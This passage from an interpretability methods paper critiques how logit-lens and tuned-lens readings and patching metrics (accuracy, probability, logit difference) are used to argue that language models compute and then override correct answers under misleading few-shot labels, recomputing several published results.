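the projection of the normalized state onto one fixed direction. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, a comparison of open and closed language models, use the same expression and call it a valid estimate of the log-odds at depth *l*. It is certainly a log-odds. Taking it for the model's provisional answer requires a further assumption, namely that layer *l* already writes the difference between dogs and cats along the direction that the output matrix reads after layer *L*. Training does not enforce this. The next layer receives the whole vector and can use any direction in it, so a middle layer can store the distinction anywhere, provided that some later layer moves it into place.

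Normalization adds a smaller complication because it divides the vector by its size, so anything that lengthens the vector in an unrelated direction shrinks the decoded margin. Chlenski and colleagues analyzed this effect at the last layer and found it to be small in the pair of models they examined most closely.

### What goes wrong before the last layers

The researcher nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020 with GPT-2, where it works reasonably well, but found a year later that it extracted little of use from the GPT-Neo models. Belrose and colleagues measured the problem by comparing each vocabulary token's average probability under the lens with its average probability at the model's output, over a large sample of text. In GPT-Neo-2.7B the two distributions differed by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. This means, roughly, that the lens gave the tokens the model actually outputs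 only a sixteenth to a thirty-second of the probability they should have had. By the same measure, the final outputs of Pythia-160M and Pythia-12B, a model 75 times larger, differ by only 0.0068 bits.

The lens failed more crudely in BLOOM and OPT-125M, where its top token at more than half the layers was often the most recent input token. At the end of the film prompt, that would be the colon after "Label".

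Belrose and colleagues give two reasons. The later layers add something that isn't zero on average, and leaving it out shifts every reading by much the same amount. Separately, the directions along which the residual stream varies change with depth, often abruptly at the last layer, so the output matrix can miss information that an earlier layer holds in another form. Their remedy, the tuned lens, gives each layer a learned matrix *A*ₗ and a learned offset *c*ₗ:

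logit of *t* at layer *l* = *w*ₜ · Norm(*A*ₗ*h*ₗ + *c*ₗ).

The offset stands in for the missing average, and the matrix translates from the layer's own directions into those of the output.

A layer-by-layer comparison in *Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) shows how much the choice of lens matters. The paper applied both lenses to GPT-2 Small on 204,800 tokens of Wikipedia text and counted how often each layer's top token was the actual next token.

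| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens, % | 3.0 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 5.0 | 5.9 | 8.6 | 10.8 | 17.0 | 22.7 | 29.5 | 34.4 | 39.0 |
| Tuned lens, % | 9.0 | 9.7 | 10.7 | 11.7 | 12.6 | 16.2 | 19.0 | 24.6 | 29.7 | 34.9 | 37.3 | 39.0 |

If "onset" means the first layer above 10%, it falls at layer 6 with the logit lens and at layer 2 with the tuned lens. With a threshold of 20% or 30%, the two lenses differ by only one layer. In percentage points, the gap between the lenses is widest at layer 6, which is halfway through the model and roughly where the published claims about override begin, although Balogh emphasizes the correction to the earliest layers.

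*Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (Oskin, 2026) reports a larger shift. When a 12-layer model completed "It was the best of times, it was the" with "worst", relevant words appeared only at layers 9 to 11 with the logit lens, but from layer 3 with the tuned lens, six layers earlier. At layer 3, "worst" is the last of five words listed, after "confusion", "highlight", "main" and "frustration". This is one prompt in a model built for the purpose. The comparison also changes the position being read, since the logit-lens results all come from the final position, while the tuned-lens results come from wherever in the prompt each layer's output looked most relevant. Six layers is therefore better taken as an upper estimate of the effect of the lens alone. Oskin's aggregate figures are more reliable, and they show that a learned lens raised decoding accuracy in the middle layers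 from 5–8% to 30–36%.

Even a tuned lens recovers little information about the input from the first layers. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) applied one to Wikipedia passages cut off at random points. After the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top-ranked tokens were among the ten most common in the corpus, compared with about a third at the output. The model later replaced about 80% of these early predictions. Gupta and colleagues regard them as statistical guesses that the model makes before it has gathered any context. But a lens trained to match the final output would also favour common tokens wherever the layer contained little usable information, so the lens may produce part of the pattern. Gupta and colleagues report ablations of the lens that support their interpretation.

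On classification prompts, researchers found that the possible labels rise to the top ranks only over roughly the first half of the model. Before that, "positive" and "negative" both rank far down the list, and whichever happens to be higher counts as the layer's answer.

### How a constant bias imitates a right answer

Suppose that half the test items describe dogs and half describe cats. The decoded margin for item *i* at layer *l* can always be split into three parts:

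*d*ₗ(*i*) = *b*ₗ + *y*ᵢ*s*ₗ + *e*ᵢ,

where *y*ᵢ is +1 for a dog and −1 for a cat. The bias *b*ₗ is the average margin over both classes. The class signal *s*ₗ is half the distance between the average for dogs and the average for cats, and *e*ᵢ is whatever is left over for the individual item. The bias includes the constant error of the lens, along with any general leaning towards one word that the prompt has produced so far. Only *s*ₗ bears on whether the layer distinguishes dogs from cats.

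A dog item counts as correct when its margin, *b* + *s* + *e*, is above zero, and a cat item when its margin, *b* − *s* + *e*, is below zero. If *b* is positive and well above *s*, and the individual variation *e* is small, every dog item is scored correct and every cat item wrong. The same happens if *s* is exactly zero.

The table gives the accuracies when *e* is normally distributed with a standard deviation of one logit. The last column gives the accuracies after subtracting *b* from every margin.

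| Signal *s* | Bias *b* | Dog items | Cat items | Both classes | Both, bias removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 99.98% | 0.6% | 50.3% | 69% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 69% | 69% | 69% | 69% |
| 3 | 0 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |

A layer with no information about the animal scores the same on dog items alone as a layer that separates the two classes almost perfectly. Scoring both classes distinguishes these layers, but with a signal of 0.5 and a bias of 3, the score is close to 50% even though the layer carries some information about the animal. Removing the bias makes that information detectable.

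A bias of 3 logits is plausible. Belrose and colleagues measured a bias of 4 bits in GPT-Neo, which corresponds to 2.8 logits, although this is an average over the whole vocabulary and the bias for any particular pair of words could be much larger or smaller.

### Liu's middle layers

Liu argues that Llama-3.2-1B computes the right answer and then overrides it. The main evidence, which Liu calls the critical observation, is that the logit lens is about 100% accurate at layers 9 to 11 under both homogeneous and balanced labels. But this accuracy was measured only on dog descriptions, using the untrained lens. One would expect the same result whether the middle layers encode "dog" or the lens favours the word "dog" by a few logits at those layers.

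The balanced-label control makes the second possibility harder to dismiss. Its accuracy also falls, from about 100% at layer 11 to 49% at the output. If the middle layers had computed the answer, the model then lost it on about half the items, even though every demonstration was correctly labelled and both labels were present. Misleading labels can't explain that loss, so they explain at most the difference between 49% and zero.

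In Liu's main results, Llama-3.2-1B scored 51% on control prompts with balanced labels, with a spread of 39 points, presumably the standard deviation over random orderings of the demonstrations. If each of ten dog items had an independent 51% chance of success, the standard deviation would be about 16 points. A spread of 39 means that nearly all items succeed under some orderings and nearly all fail under others. This suggests a constant that shifts with the order of the demonstrations. Liu's recency test, in which one final "dog" demonstration moved accuracy from 0% to 100%, supports this interpretation.

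A model with no class signal at any layer could produce all the accuracy levels that Liu reports here. If the lens favours "dog" by 3 logits at layers 9 to 11 whatever the input, accuracy there is 100% for both kinds of prompt. If that lens error then fades in the upper layers while the model copies a recent label, accuracy drops to zero with eight "cat" labels and to about 50% with balanced labels in random order, since the last label is "dog" half the time. Llama-3.2-1B has surely learned that dogs bark, and Liu reports that without demonstrations the models got 90% to 100% on this task (by the paper's definition of accuracy, again on dog items). Real encoding in the middle layers therefore remains quite plausible, but the lens curves aren't evidence for it.

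Liu anticipates an objection of this kind, acknowledging that the untuned lens has known calibration problems, and replies that the comparison between conditions controls for them because both use the same lens and the same target word. This is right about the difference between the conditions. For a dog item, subtracting one margin from the other gives

(*b* + *s*) under balanced labels − (*b* + *s*) under homogeneous labels,

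and whatever the lens adds equally to both cancels. So the reply protects the finding that the two conditions diverge. The claim that the model encoded the right answer is a different matter, because it concerns the level of *s* under homogeneous labels, and the subtraction says nothing about levels.

The reply also fails because a shared bias cancels when margins are subtracted, but Liu compares accuracies, which depend only on the sign of each margin. Suppose the lens adds 5 logits in favour of "dog", and the true margins are +2 under balanced labels and −2 under homogeneous ones. The decoded margins are then +7 and +3, so accuracy is 100% in both conditions. The bias would hide a four-logit difference between a right answer and a wrong one. Because a large bias produces this agreement at 100%, the agreement cannot count as evidence that the bias is harmless.

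Running the lens on cat descriptions would go a long way towards settling this. Liu tested the reverse arrangement, with "dog" on every demonstration and cat descriptions as queries, but reports accuracy only at the output. It was 0% in three Pythia models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters and 10% in one of 6.9 billion. In the version with four animals, it was 0% in all three models tested, including Llama-3.2-1B. If the middle layers encode the animal, lens readings for cat items should also be close to 100% at layers 9 to 11. If the lens is biased towards "dog", they should be close to zero. The ordinary control prompts with cat queries would work just as well for this test.

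Liu's other defence is that the causal claim rests on activation patching, which does not involve the lens. But the patches copy attention outputs from the balanced-label control run into the homogeneous-label run, so when "dog" recovers, the information about the animal may have come from the patch. The experiment shows that the control run's outputs can restore the answer, but not whether the homogeneous-label run already contained it at layer 10.

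The curves are much more reliable in the later layers. At the last layer, the lens gives the model's own output, and in Balogh's comparison the error is still small one layer earlier. The collapse to 0% by layer 14 of 16 is therefore easier to defend than the 100% before it, and the first half of "encode-then-override" lacks support. Belrose and colleagues argue that such curves in general are not a record of rational belief, because the lens's bias is predictable and anyone who knew it could profitably bet against the early readings.

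### What calibration adds

Halawi and colleagues designed their measurement to handle this kind of bias. They sampled the classes in equal proportions and scored calibrated accuracy, which compares the true label's probability with that label's median probability, not with the other label's probability. A constant preference for one label raises its probability on every item and its median by the same amount, so the preference cancels out. For *k* labels, the threshold is the (*k* − 1)/*k* quantile of the readings, which is the median when there are two labels.

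They also ran the analysis on GPT-J without calibration. The early layers became much noisier, and their accuracy fell to chance on some datasets. As in the second row of the invented table, the layers carried a class signal, but the bias was large enough to hide it. Under flipped labels, intermediate layers still beat the full model on most datasets, so calibration did not create the effect, but it did change how many datasets showed the effect and how early it appeared.

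Calibrated accuracy does not describe the model's actual answers. Suppose a model gives "cat" a 95% probability for every cat description and 90% for every dog description. It always answers "cat", yet its calibrated accuracy is 100% because the small difference in probability separates the two classes perfectly. Calibrated accuracy is suitable for testing whether a layer distinguishes the classes. To show that the misleading label has overtaken the true one, researchers need raw margins for both classes, preferably from layers close to the output, where the lens can be trusted.

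The accuracies below show how much better the middle layers do under flipped labels after calibration. Each is an average over the fourteen datasets, with a standard error of about 1.5 points.

| Model, with the layer decoded | Flipped labels, full model | Flipped labels, early | Correct labels, full model | Correct labels, early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL, layer 30 of 48 | 42.0% | 44.6% | 54.2% | 53.7% |
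| GPT-J, layer 16 of 28 | 37.4% | 47.7% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B, layer 32 of 44 | 45.2% | 46.1% | 61.7% | 62.2% |

The gain is ten points in GPT-J and small in the other two models. It seems widespread, since stopping at layer 27 of GPT-NeoX beat the full model on 14 of 16 datasets (a count that includes two toy tasks). Even in GPT-J, the flipped prompts are already 16 points behind the correct ones at layer 16. The flipped labels affect the middle layers less than the output, but this doesn't show that those layers contain the right answer.

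Halawi and colleagues also found that with *correct* demonstrations, stopping at the critical layer improved accuracy on most datasets in every model. This matches the drop in Liu's balanced-label control and suggests that some of the late decline in accuracy under misleading labels would occur under any labels. Only the amount by which that decline exceeds the decline under correct labels should count as an effect of the misleading labels.

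The wording of the prompt matters as well. The film-review sentences of SST-2 were tested in fifteen formats, which varied features such as the words before the review and the names of the labels. With flipped labels, accuracy rose and then fell across the layers in ten formats. Four showed no such rise, and one performed badly under both flipped and correct labels. The characteristic shape was therefore absent in a third of the formats, even with calibration and enough data. Liu tested five kinds of separator in three Pythia models, and accuracy at the output stayed at 0% throughout. This shows that the behaviour is robust, but it is little evidence that the lens curves are, because they are measured separately and can change shape even when the final answers don't.

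### The tuned lens as a remedy

The tuned lens removes most of the average bias that Belrose and colleagues measured, and its predictions fit the text better than the logit lens's at every depth. They trained it by adjusting *A*ₗ and *c*ₗ to bring the decoded distribution as close as possible to the model's final output on ordinary text, leaving the model unchanged. Unlike a probe trained on correct labels, the lens is trained to match the model's output, so its training does not reward learning facts that the model lacks.

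This training creates two problems for studying label override. The first is that the lens is "unbiased" only on average: each token's mean probability over the training text is the same under the lens as at the output. The lens can still be biased towards "dog" over "cat" after eight demonstrations in a fixed format. Gupta and colleagues saw a similar preference when they gave Pythia-6.9B four demonstrations from SST-2 and decoded its layers with the tuned lens. On average, "positive" outranked "negative" up to the last layer, so the middle layers would have looked very accurate if they had scored only positive reviews. They also found similar preferences in their other models, with extreme ones in GPT2-XL, and a preference for option A on multiple-choice questions in the middle layers of Pythia-6.9B. Whether these preferences come from the lens or the model, the remedy is again to score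 both classes.

The other consequence is that a tuned lens is pulled towards the final answer. At layer 10, it gives a linear map's best guess at what the model will output several layers later. If the state at layer 10 encodes that the description is about a dog, and that usually leads to "dog" in ordinary text, the lens will decode "dog" even if no layer has started to produce the word. Likewise, a signal that the last eight labels were identical usually leads to repetition, so the lens may decode "cat" well before the model writes it in a form that the output matrix can read. In both cases the answer appears earlier than with a logit lens. A divergence layer from a tuned lens is closer to the first point from which the outcome is predictable, while one from a logit lens is closer to the point where the label reaches its output form. Studies that use different lenses are therefore likely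 to disagree about the layer, and Balogh's and Oskin's comparisons suggest a disagreement of between one and six layers in a twelve-layer model.

Misleading prompts also differ from the training text in how the later layers use the earlier layers' output. A lens fitted to the usual continuation will tend to show that continuation in the middle layers, and here it is the answer that word meaning favours. This alone could produce a curve that starts with the right answer and ends with the wrong one.

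Belrose and colleagues used the tuned lens to extend the flipped-label results to new models. Halawi and colleagues mention that in one of them, BLOOM-560M, intermediate layers again did better than the output. The logit lens breaks down on BLOOM models, so this replication is useful for showing that the rise and fall under flipped labels isn't specific to that lens. It lends less support to any particular layer number.

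A simpler remedy for the constant part of the bias is to subtract it. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) did this in *Reading Between the Dots* for two very large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, which can work out intermediate results while reading meaningless filler such as dots. At every layer and position, they subtracted the average logit lens scores over all examples, leaving only what distinguished each example from the others. Depending on the task, the right intermediate value was then among the top two tokens in 35% to 85% of examples. They also repeated their basic lens readings on DeepSeek V3 with a separately fitted alternative, the Jacobian lens, and found the strongest readings at the same layers and positions, with accuracies within two points. The untrained lens can evidently be good enough. For two labels, subtracting the average margin over equal numbers of dog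 and cat items removes *b* exactly, which requires running the cat items but no training.

### Decodable and used

Even if a layer passes all these checks, so that its decoded margin separates the classes without help from a constant, later layers may not use what the lens found. Trained probes are the weakest evidence on this question. Halawi and colleagues note that with an easy task and a vector of several thousand dimensions, a probe can succeed on almost any layer, because training can select whichever direction works. They consider the logit lens more meaningful, since the model itself decodes from the lens's direction. This is a fair point, but the model does so only after the last layer, and the layers in between can add to the label direction, cancel it or make no use of it.

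Testing whether a model uses a decoded value requires changing the value and checking how the answer changes. Brauer and colleagues used 500 pairs of arithmetic questions. The questions in each pair shared one number and differed in the other, such as the age at which someone died. They transplanted what the model had stored at the filler positions from one question (the donor) into the other. In DeepSeek V3 with 100 dots of filler, the donor question's answer rose from rank 96 to rank 11 among the model's candidate answers, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. In a second task with systems of equations, the transplant changed the answer in about 35% of cases but produced the donor's answer in only 6%, so most of the changes came from disrupting the model's computation.

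These results show that the model uses the information, since the donor's specific answer would not rise by chance. They also show that information can affect the answer much less than its decodability suggests. However, a weak or failed transplant does not prove that the information goes unused. The rest of the target prompt is unchanged, so the model can still get the original number from the question, and it may hold a second copy elsewhere. When Brauer and colleagues transplanted only the positions where the lens had decoded one of the numbers, they got most of the effect of transplanting the whole filler. Transplanting the remaining positions had almost no effect. A match between where the lens finds a value and where changing it affects the answer is stronger evidence than either result alone.

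The nearest equivalent for classification prompts is an experiment by Gupta and colleagues. They took the state at the answer position while Pythia-6.9B classified a film review and inserted it at the same layer in a run on a multiple-choice question. When they inserted it in an early layer, the model still answered A, B, C or D. Past a certain depth, it answered "positive" or "negative" instead. The change came at about the layer where the tuned lens first ranked the permitted labels at the top. The lens therefore tracks information that the model uses about which set of labels to answer from. The experiment did not score whether the inserted state also carried the right choice between "positive" and "negative", which is what matters for override.

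## Accuracy, probability or logit difference

Decoding a layer or running a patched model gives one logit for every token in the vocabulary. To draw a curve or rank components, researchers have to reduce those logits to a single number. Halawi and colleagues plot calibrated accuracy. Liu plots accuracy across layers but scores patches by probability, while Gao and Gao use the logit difference. For the same runs, the choice of measure can change which layer or head appears to matter most.

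### Five ways to score an answer

*T* is the true label, *F* is the misleading label, and *K* is the number of possible labels. *F* is the label that the demonstrations imply under flipped labels, and the repeated label under homogeneous labels.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | share of items on which *p*_T exceeds the probability of every other label |
| Label probability | *p*_T = exp(*z*_T) / Σᵤ exp(*z*ᵤ), with the sum over the whole vocabulary |
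| Margin (logit difference) | *d* = *z*_T − *z*_F = log(*p*_T / *p*_F) |
| Permuted score | share of items on which *p*_F exceeds the probability of every other label, sometimes divided by 1/*K* |
| Label-set probability | *S* = Σₖ *p*ₖ, with the sum over the *K* labels only |

With two labels, these measures are closely related. Accuracy depends only on the sign of *d*, the permuted score is one minus accuracy, and

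*p*_T = *S* / (1 + exp(−*d*)).

Label probability therefore mixes two quantities. Suppose it falls from 80% to 40%. If *S* has halved and *d* has stayed the same, the model has become less likely to answer with either label but has not shifted towards the misleading one, so this is not override. If *S* is still 1, the fall is override, because *d* has gone from +1.4 to −0.4 and the misleading label is now the more likely of the two.

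### When the override starts and when the answer changes

In a hypothetical 12-layer model, word meaning gives the true label a lead of 6 logits by layer 5. Under correct labels, the lead stays at 6. Under flipped labels, each layer from 6 to 12 reduces it by 1.5 logits. The example assumes that the leads for individual items vary around the average with a standard deviation of one logit, that the lens adds no bias, and that the two labels share all the probability.

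| Layer | Margin, correct labels | Margin, flipped labels | Accuracy, flipped labels | *p*_T for an average item, flipped labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | +6 | +6 | 100% | 99.8% |
| 6 | +6 | +4.5 | 100% | 98.9% |
| 7 | +6 | +3 | 99.9% | 95.3% |
| 8 | +6 | +1.5 | 93% | 82% |
| 9 | +6 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | +6 | −1.5 | 7% | 18% |
| 11 | +6 | −3 | 0.1% | 4.7% |
| 12 | +6 | −4.5 | 0% | 1.1% |

All seven layers contribute equally, as the margin column shows. A researcher who plotted accuracy would place the override at layers 9 and 10, where 87% of the fall occurs, and would find no sign of it at layer 6 or 7. The fall in probability is less concentrated in layers 9 and 10, but they still account for 64% of it, compared with 29% of the change in margin.

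The crossing at layer 9 also depends on how strongly word meaning initially favoured the true label. If the initial lead had been 3 logits instead of 6, accuracy would have reached 50% at layer 7, although the same layers would be responsible for the override. Two tasks can therefore cross at different depths because the meanings of their label words favour the true label by different amounts. Greater scatter among items would make the same process look gradual instead of sudden. With a standard deviation of 3 logits, accuracy would already be down to 84% at layer 7 and would still be 16% at layer 11.

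Liu takes the sharper fall in accuracy in Llama-3.2-1B as a sign that the override is more spatially concentrated there than in Pythia-1B. The patching results suggest the opposite, since the best three layers close 41.9% of the gap in Llama, while layers 7, 10 and 11 together close 98.4% in Pythia. Accuracy can fall suddenly even when many layers each make a small contribution, as in the table.

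Results on the number of demonstrations need similar caution. In Qwen3-8B, accuracy on dog descriptions fell from 42% when seven of the eight labels were "cat" to 0% when all eight were, and Liu suggests that the model crosses a commitment threshold there. Liu also argues that the metric did not create the pattern, because the pattern also appears in the probability of "dog", which is continuous. But a continuous measure can still change very steeply, and only a measure close to linear in the logits would show whether the eighth label has an unusually large effect. The eighth "cat" also replaces the last "dog", and Liu found that a single "dog" can decide the answer if it comes right before the query, so part of the drop may come from losing that demonstration.

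### The same patches under two metrics

In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) made a controlled comparison of metrics on a different task, factual recall in GPT-2 XL. They used 145 pairs of prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", and copied MLP outputs from the intact prompt into a run on the corrupted one, five adjacent layers at a time, at every token position. Meng and colleagues had suggested that the model recalls a fact mainly at the last token of the subject's name. To test how much the metric affects this result, Zhang and Nanda summed the patching effects over all layers at the last subject token and divided by the total for the middle subject tokens.

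| How the prompt was corrupted | Ratio, scored by probability | Ratio, scored by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Another subject's name in place of the original | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Random noise added to the subject | 1.74 | 0.77 |

Each row compares metrics computed from the same outputs. With replaced names, the last subject token appears more than four times as important as the middle ones when measured by probability, but only slightly more important when measured by logit difference. With noise, which position appears more important depends on the metric. Zhang and Nanda saw the same tendency with other window sizes and in GPT-J.

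In a hypothetical example, the corrupted run has a margin of −4 logits, patching one position adds 2 logits, and patching another adds 4. The second patch is twice as strong on the logit scale. But if the two answers share all the probability, the first patch raises the right answer from 1.8% to 12% and the second raises it to 50%, so the second looks nearly five times as strong by probability gain.

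The two metrics can also differ because probability is spread over the whole vocabulary. On the intact prompts, GPT-2 XL gave the right answer an average probability of only 49%, but the right answer's average margin over the paired answer was 6.85 logits, or odds of more than 900 to one. Most of the remaining probability must have gone to words that were neither answer. A patch that changes only the logits of those other words changes the right answer's probability but not the margin.

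Zhang and Nanda's ratios show that the metrics disagree, but don't show which is closer to the model's computation. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, argue for the logit difference on the grounds that the residual stream is a sum. Apart from the final normalization, whatever a component adds to the stream adds a fixed amount to the margin. They give the example of a head that always lowers the logit of a repeated name by one. That head contributes +1 to the margin of the other name, whatever the rest of the model has done. A component can't easily arrange to add 20 percentage points of probability, because the same push has a different effect from each starting point. By their estimate, 2 extra logits can be worth 1 percentage point or 40. (With only two answers, the maximum is 46 points, for a move from −1 to +1.)

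They consider accuracy and rank even less suitable for a first search through a model. When many components each contribute a little, most of them cross no threshold and appear irrelevant, while the one that happens to change the answer appears solely responsible. They object less to using accuracy to confirm a finished hypothesis, since researchers often ultimately want to know whether the model gets the answer right. They recommend computing several metrics and trusting the logit difference most when these disagree.

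The argument from addition applies only to what a component writes directly into the final stream. Using the logit scale removes a distortion introduced by the softmax function, but a patch also changes the input of every later layer, and those layers can still respond nonlinearly.

### Components that work against the answer

Probability can't fall below zero, so it can hide components that make the right answer less likely. Zhang and Nanda demonstrate this on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where GPT-2 small should answer "Mary". Earlier research had identified two heads that push against the right name. After Zhang and Nanda replaced names in the sentences, the probability of "Mary" averaged only 0.03, so no patch could lower that average by more than 0.03. They counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations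 from the mean, which put the cut-off for negative effects at −0.027. One of the two opposing heads scored −0.022, so it went undetected when they used probability, but they detected it with the logit difference. When they instead replaced the first two names with unrelated ones, they detected three helpful heads and both opposing heads with the logit difference, but only one helpful head with probability.

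Patches into a misleading-label run start from a probability near zero, so they have little room to lower it. In Liu's main patching experiment on Pythia-1B, the average probability of "dog" was 0.048 under homogeneous labels and 0.443 under balanced ones. Measured as a share of that 0.395 gap, a patch that drove "dog" to zero would score only −12%, while a helpful patch could score 100% or more.

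Some heads probably resist the override. Gao and Gao found "brake" heads that push against the most recent label. Under homogeneous labels, such a head would push against "cat". Replacing its output with its output from a balanced prompt would tend to weaken that push and make "dog" less likely. A search that scores heads by probability would give this head a small negative score, however strong it was.

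### Liu's heads on another scale

Liu ranked all 128 attention heads in Pythia-1B by how much of the probability gap each closed when patched alone, then patched the top one, two, four and eight together. Log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), are much closer to linear in the logits than probabilities are. Converting the published mean probabilities gives log-odds of −2.99 for the misleading run and −0.23 for the control run, a gap of 2.76.

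The top head closes 16.7% of the probability gap, which raises the probability to 0.048 + 0.167 × 0.395 = 0.114 and the log-odds to −2.05. This is a log-odds increase of 0.94, or 34% of the log-odds gap. The same calculation gives the other rows.

| Heads patched together | Recovery, probability | Recovery, log-odds | Gain per added head, probability | Gain per added head, log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
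| 1 | 16.7% | 34% | 16.7 points | 34 points |
| 2 | 39.1% | 59% | 22.4 | 25 |
| 4 | 87.6% | 93% | 24.3 | 17 |
| 8 | 129.8% | 117% | 10.6 | 6 |

The top head looks twice as important on the log-odds scale as on the probability scale, and each further head adds less than the one before. On the probability scale, the second head adds more than the first. Liu describes the heads as super-additive, meaning that their joint effect exceeds the sum of their separate effects. The probability figures imply this for four heads, because no head closes more than 16.7% of the gap alone, so their separate effects sum to at most 66.8%, while together they close 87.6%. In log-odds, the separate effects could sum to as much as 136%, and the four heads together reach only 93%. The heads may still be super-additive if the lower-ranked ones do very little alone, but this no longer follows from the published figures.

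The same conversion weakens the evidence that a few layers dominate. Liu reports that layers 7, 11 and 10 of Pythia-1B recover 47.8%, 42.4% and 25.9% when patched alone, while each of the other thirteen recovers less than 11%. In log-odds, the three scores become about 66%, 61% and 46%, and a score just under 11% becomes 25%. Layer 7 still recovers the most, but the relative contrast with the other layers is smaller. The three single-layer log-odds scores add up to 173%, but patching the three layers together recovers about 98%. Their effects therefore overlap considerably, perhaps because a patch at layer 7 changes what the heads in layers 10 and 11 attend to.

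In Llama-3.2-1B the correction could be larger still. Liu reports recoveries of 6.7%, 41.9% and 89.2% for the best one, three and five layers. Those results don't include the underlying probabilities for this two-animal version of the task, but in the four-animal version the model gave "dog" a probability of 0.006 under homogeneous labels and 0.563 under balanced ones. If the two-animal probabilities were similar, the recoveries would be roughly 38%, 74% and 95% in log-odds. Layer 14, which seems almost negligible at 6.7%, would then close over a third of the gap alone. Most of the apparent interaction between layers could result from measuring recovery in probability.

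These conversions are approximate. They use the log-odds of the mean probability rather than the mean of the items' log-odds. If half the items had a probability of 0.001 and half 0.095, the mean probability would still be 0.048, but the mean log-odds would be −4.6 instead of −3.0. The conversions also assume that the head experiment started and ended at the same means as the layer experiment. Log-odds compare "dog" with all other tokens, so they match the margin between "dog" and "cat" only when those two words share nearly all the probability. Liu's prompt-format tests, in which the repeated label always had a probability above 0.88, suggest that this is roughly true of the misleading run, though it may be less true of the control run. Recomputing the table exactly would require only the two logits for each item.

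On either scale, the eight heads overshoot the control run. The two prompts end in the same token, so any difference between them can reach the final position only through the attention heads. Copying the outputs of all 128 heads at that position would therefore reproduce the control answer exactly, a recovery of 100%. (Liu reports this result for all 16 layers of Llama.) If eight heads bring recovery to 130%, the other 120 must together bring it back down, though Liu doesn't draw this conclusion. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that an analysis can appear to recover all of a model's performance because it has found half of the helpful components and left out the harmful ones. The 87.6% for four heads is thus the net effect of helpful and opposing influences, not the share of the mechanism that the four heads make up.

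### What the margin leaves out

The margin compares only two logits, so it can be large even when both words are very improbable. Under Liu's nonsense labels, for example, "dog" got less than 0.2% of the probability. If it had 0.15% and "cat" had 0.03%, the margin would be +1.6 and Liu's accuracy measure would count the answer as correct, although the model would almost always produce something else.

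This also affects the baseline for word meaning. On the four-animal task without demonstrations, Llama-3.2-1B ranked the right animal first among the four 95% of the time, but gave it an average probability of only 0.002. With eight balanced demonstrations, the probability rose to 0.563 and accuracy fell to 78%. The demonstrations taught the model to answer with the name of an animal, but made it somewhat worse at choosing among the four. Accuracy measures only the second effect, whereas *S* would distinguish the two.

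Halawi and colleagues tracked *S* through the layers, along with uncalibrated accuracy, the permuted score and top-1 accuracy, which requires the true label to score higher than every other token in the vocabulary. They report that the gap between correct and flipped labels emerges in the other metrics, and then widens, as *S* rises and the model learns the label space. The critical layers therefore also appear in metrics other than calibrated accuracy.

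But GPT-J's critical layer was almost the same on every dataset, even though word meaning is presumably stronger for some labels than for others. In the invented 12-layer model, such differences would have spread the crossings over several layers. Perhaps the flipped labels take effect very abruptly in GPT-J. A less interesting possibility is that label words of any kind become readable through the lens at about that depth, making existing differences between the prompts visible. Averages over fourteen tasks can't distinguish these explanations, since both predict a gap that opens as *S* rises.

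A patch that damages the model can also look like a restoration. In a misleading run the wrong label has a high logit, and almost any disruption will bring it closer to the others. If the margin goes from −3 to 0 because the patch has destroyed all information about the answer, and the control run has a margin of +3, the recovery is 50%. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking the two labels separately to see whether the true one rose or the wrong one only fell. Probability is the safer measure here. A damaged model that spreads its answer over thousands of tokens gives "dog" almost no probability, so damage of this kind cannot explain the high scores of Liu's patches. The margin can also miss damage. If both labels' logits fall by the same amount relative to those of other words, the margin does not change, even though the model stops answering the question.

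Margins are also hard to compare between layers, because the lens's normalization changes their scale. If the vector doubles in length from layer 8 to layer 12 but its component along the label direction stays the same, a margin of +4 becomes +2. Accuracy is unaffected, since dividing by a positive number never changes the margin's sign. The margin under correct labels can be used to check for a change of scale. In the invented table it stays at +6 at every layer, so a change of scale can't explain the decline under flipped labels. Where the margins under correct and flipped labels shrink together, dividing the average margin by the spread across items at the same layer makes the layers comparable.

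### A score that can only be zero

A metric's definition can also make it uninformative, as with Krishna Kumar's "semantic override rate". The first section explained why this rate must be zero with two labels, and the same is true of the tasks with more labels. Krishna Kumar rotated the three labels for textual inference (entailment became neutral, neutral became contradiction, and contradiction became entailment) and did the same with four news topics. No label maps to itself, so the rate's two conditions exclude each other on every item of all eight datasets. The definition therefore guarantees the rate of zero that the paper reports for 320 combinations of model, dataset and random seed.

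The introduction to the same paper describes the rate differently, as the share of predictions that are correct under the inverted mapping. That would have been a sensible measure, and the paper reports it as prompt alignment. It is 52.6% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on SST-2 film reviews with eight flipped demonstrations. On a two-label task, prompt alignment is 100% minus accuracy, so it adds information only on tasks with at least three labels, where it corresponds to the permuted score.

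| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Accuracy, 8 correct | Accuracy, 8 flipped | Flipped label chosen | Each remaining label chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (inference, 3 labels) | 77.6% | 58.9% | 27.0% | 14.1% |
| SNLI (inference, 3 labels) | 74.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% | 22.3% |
| AG News (topics, 4 labels) | 85.6% | 43.9% | 20.8% | 17.7% on average |

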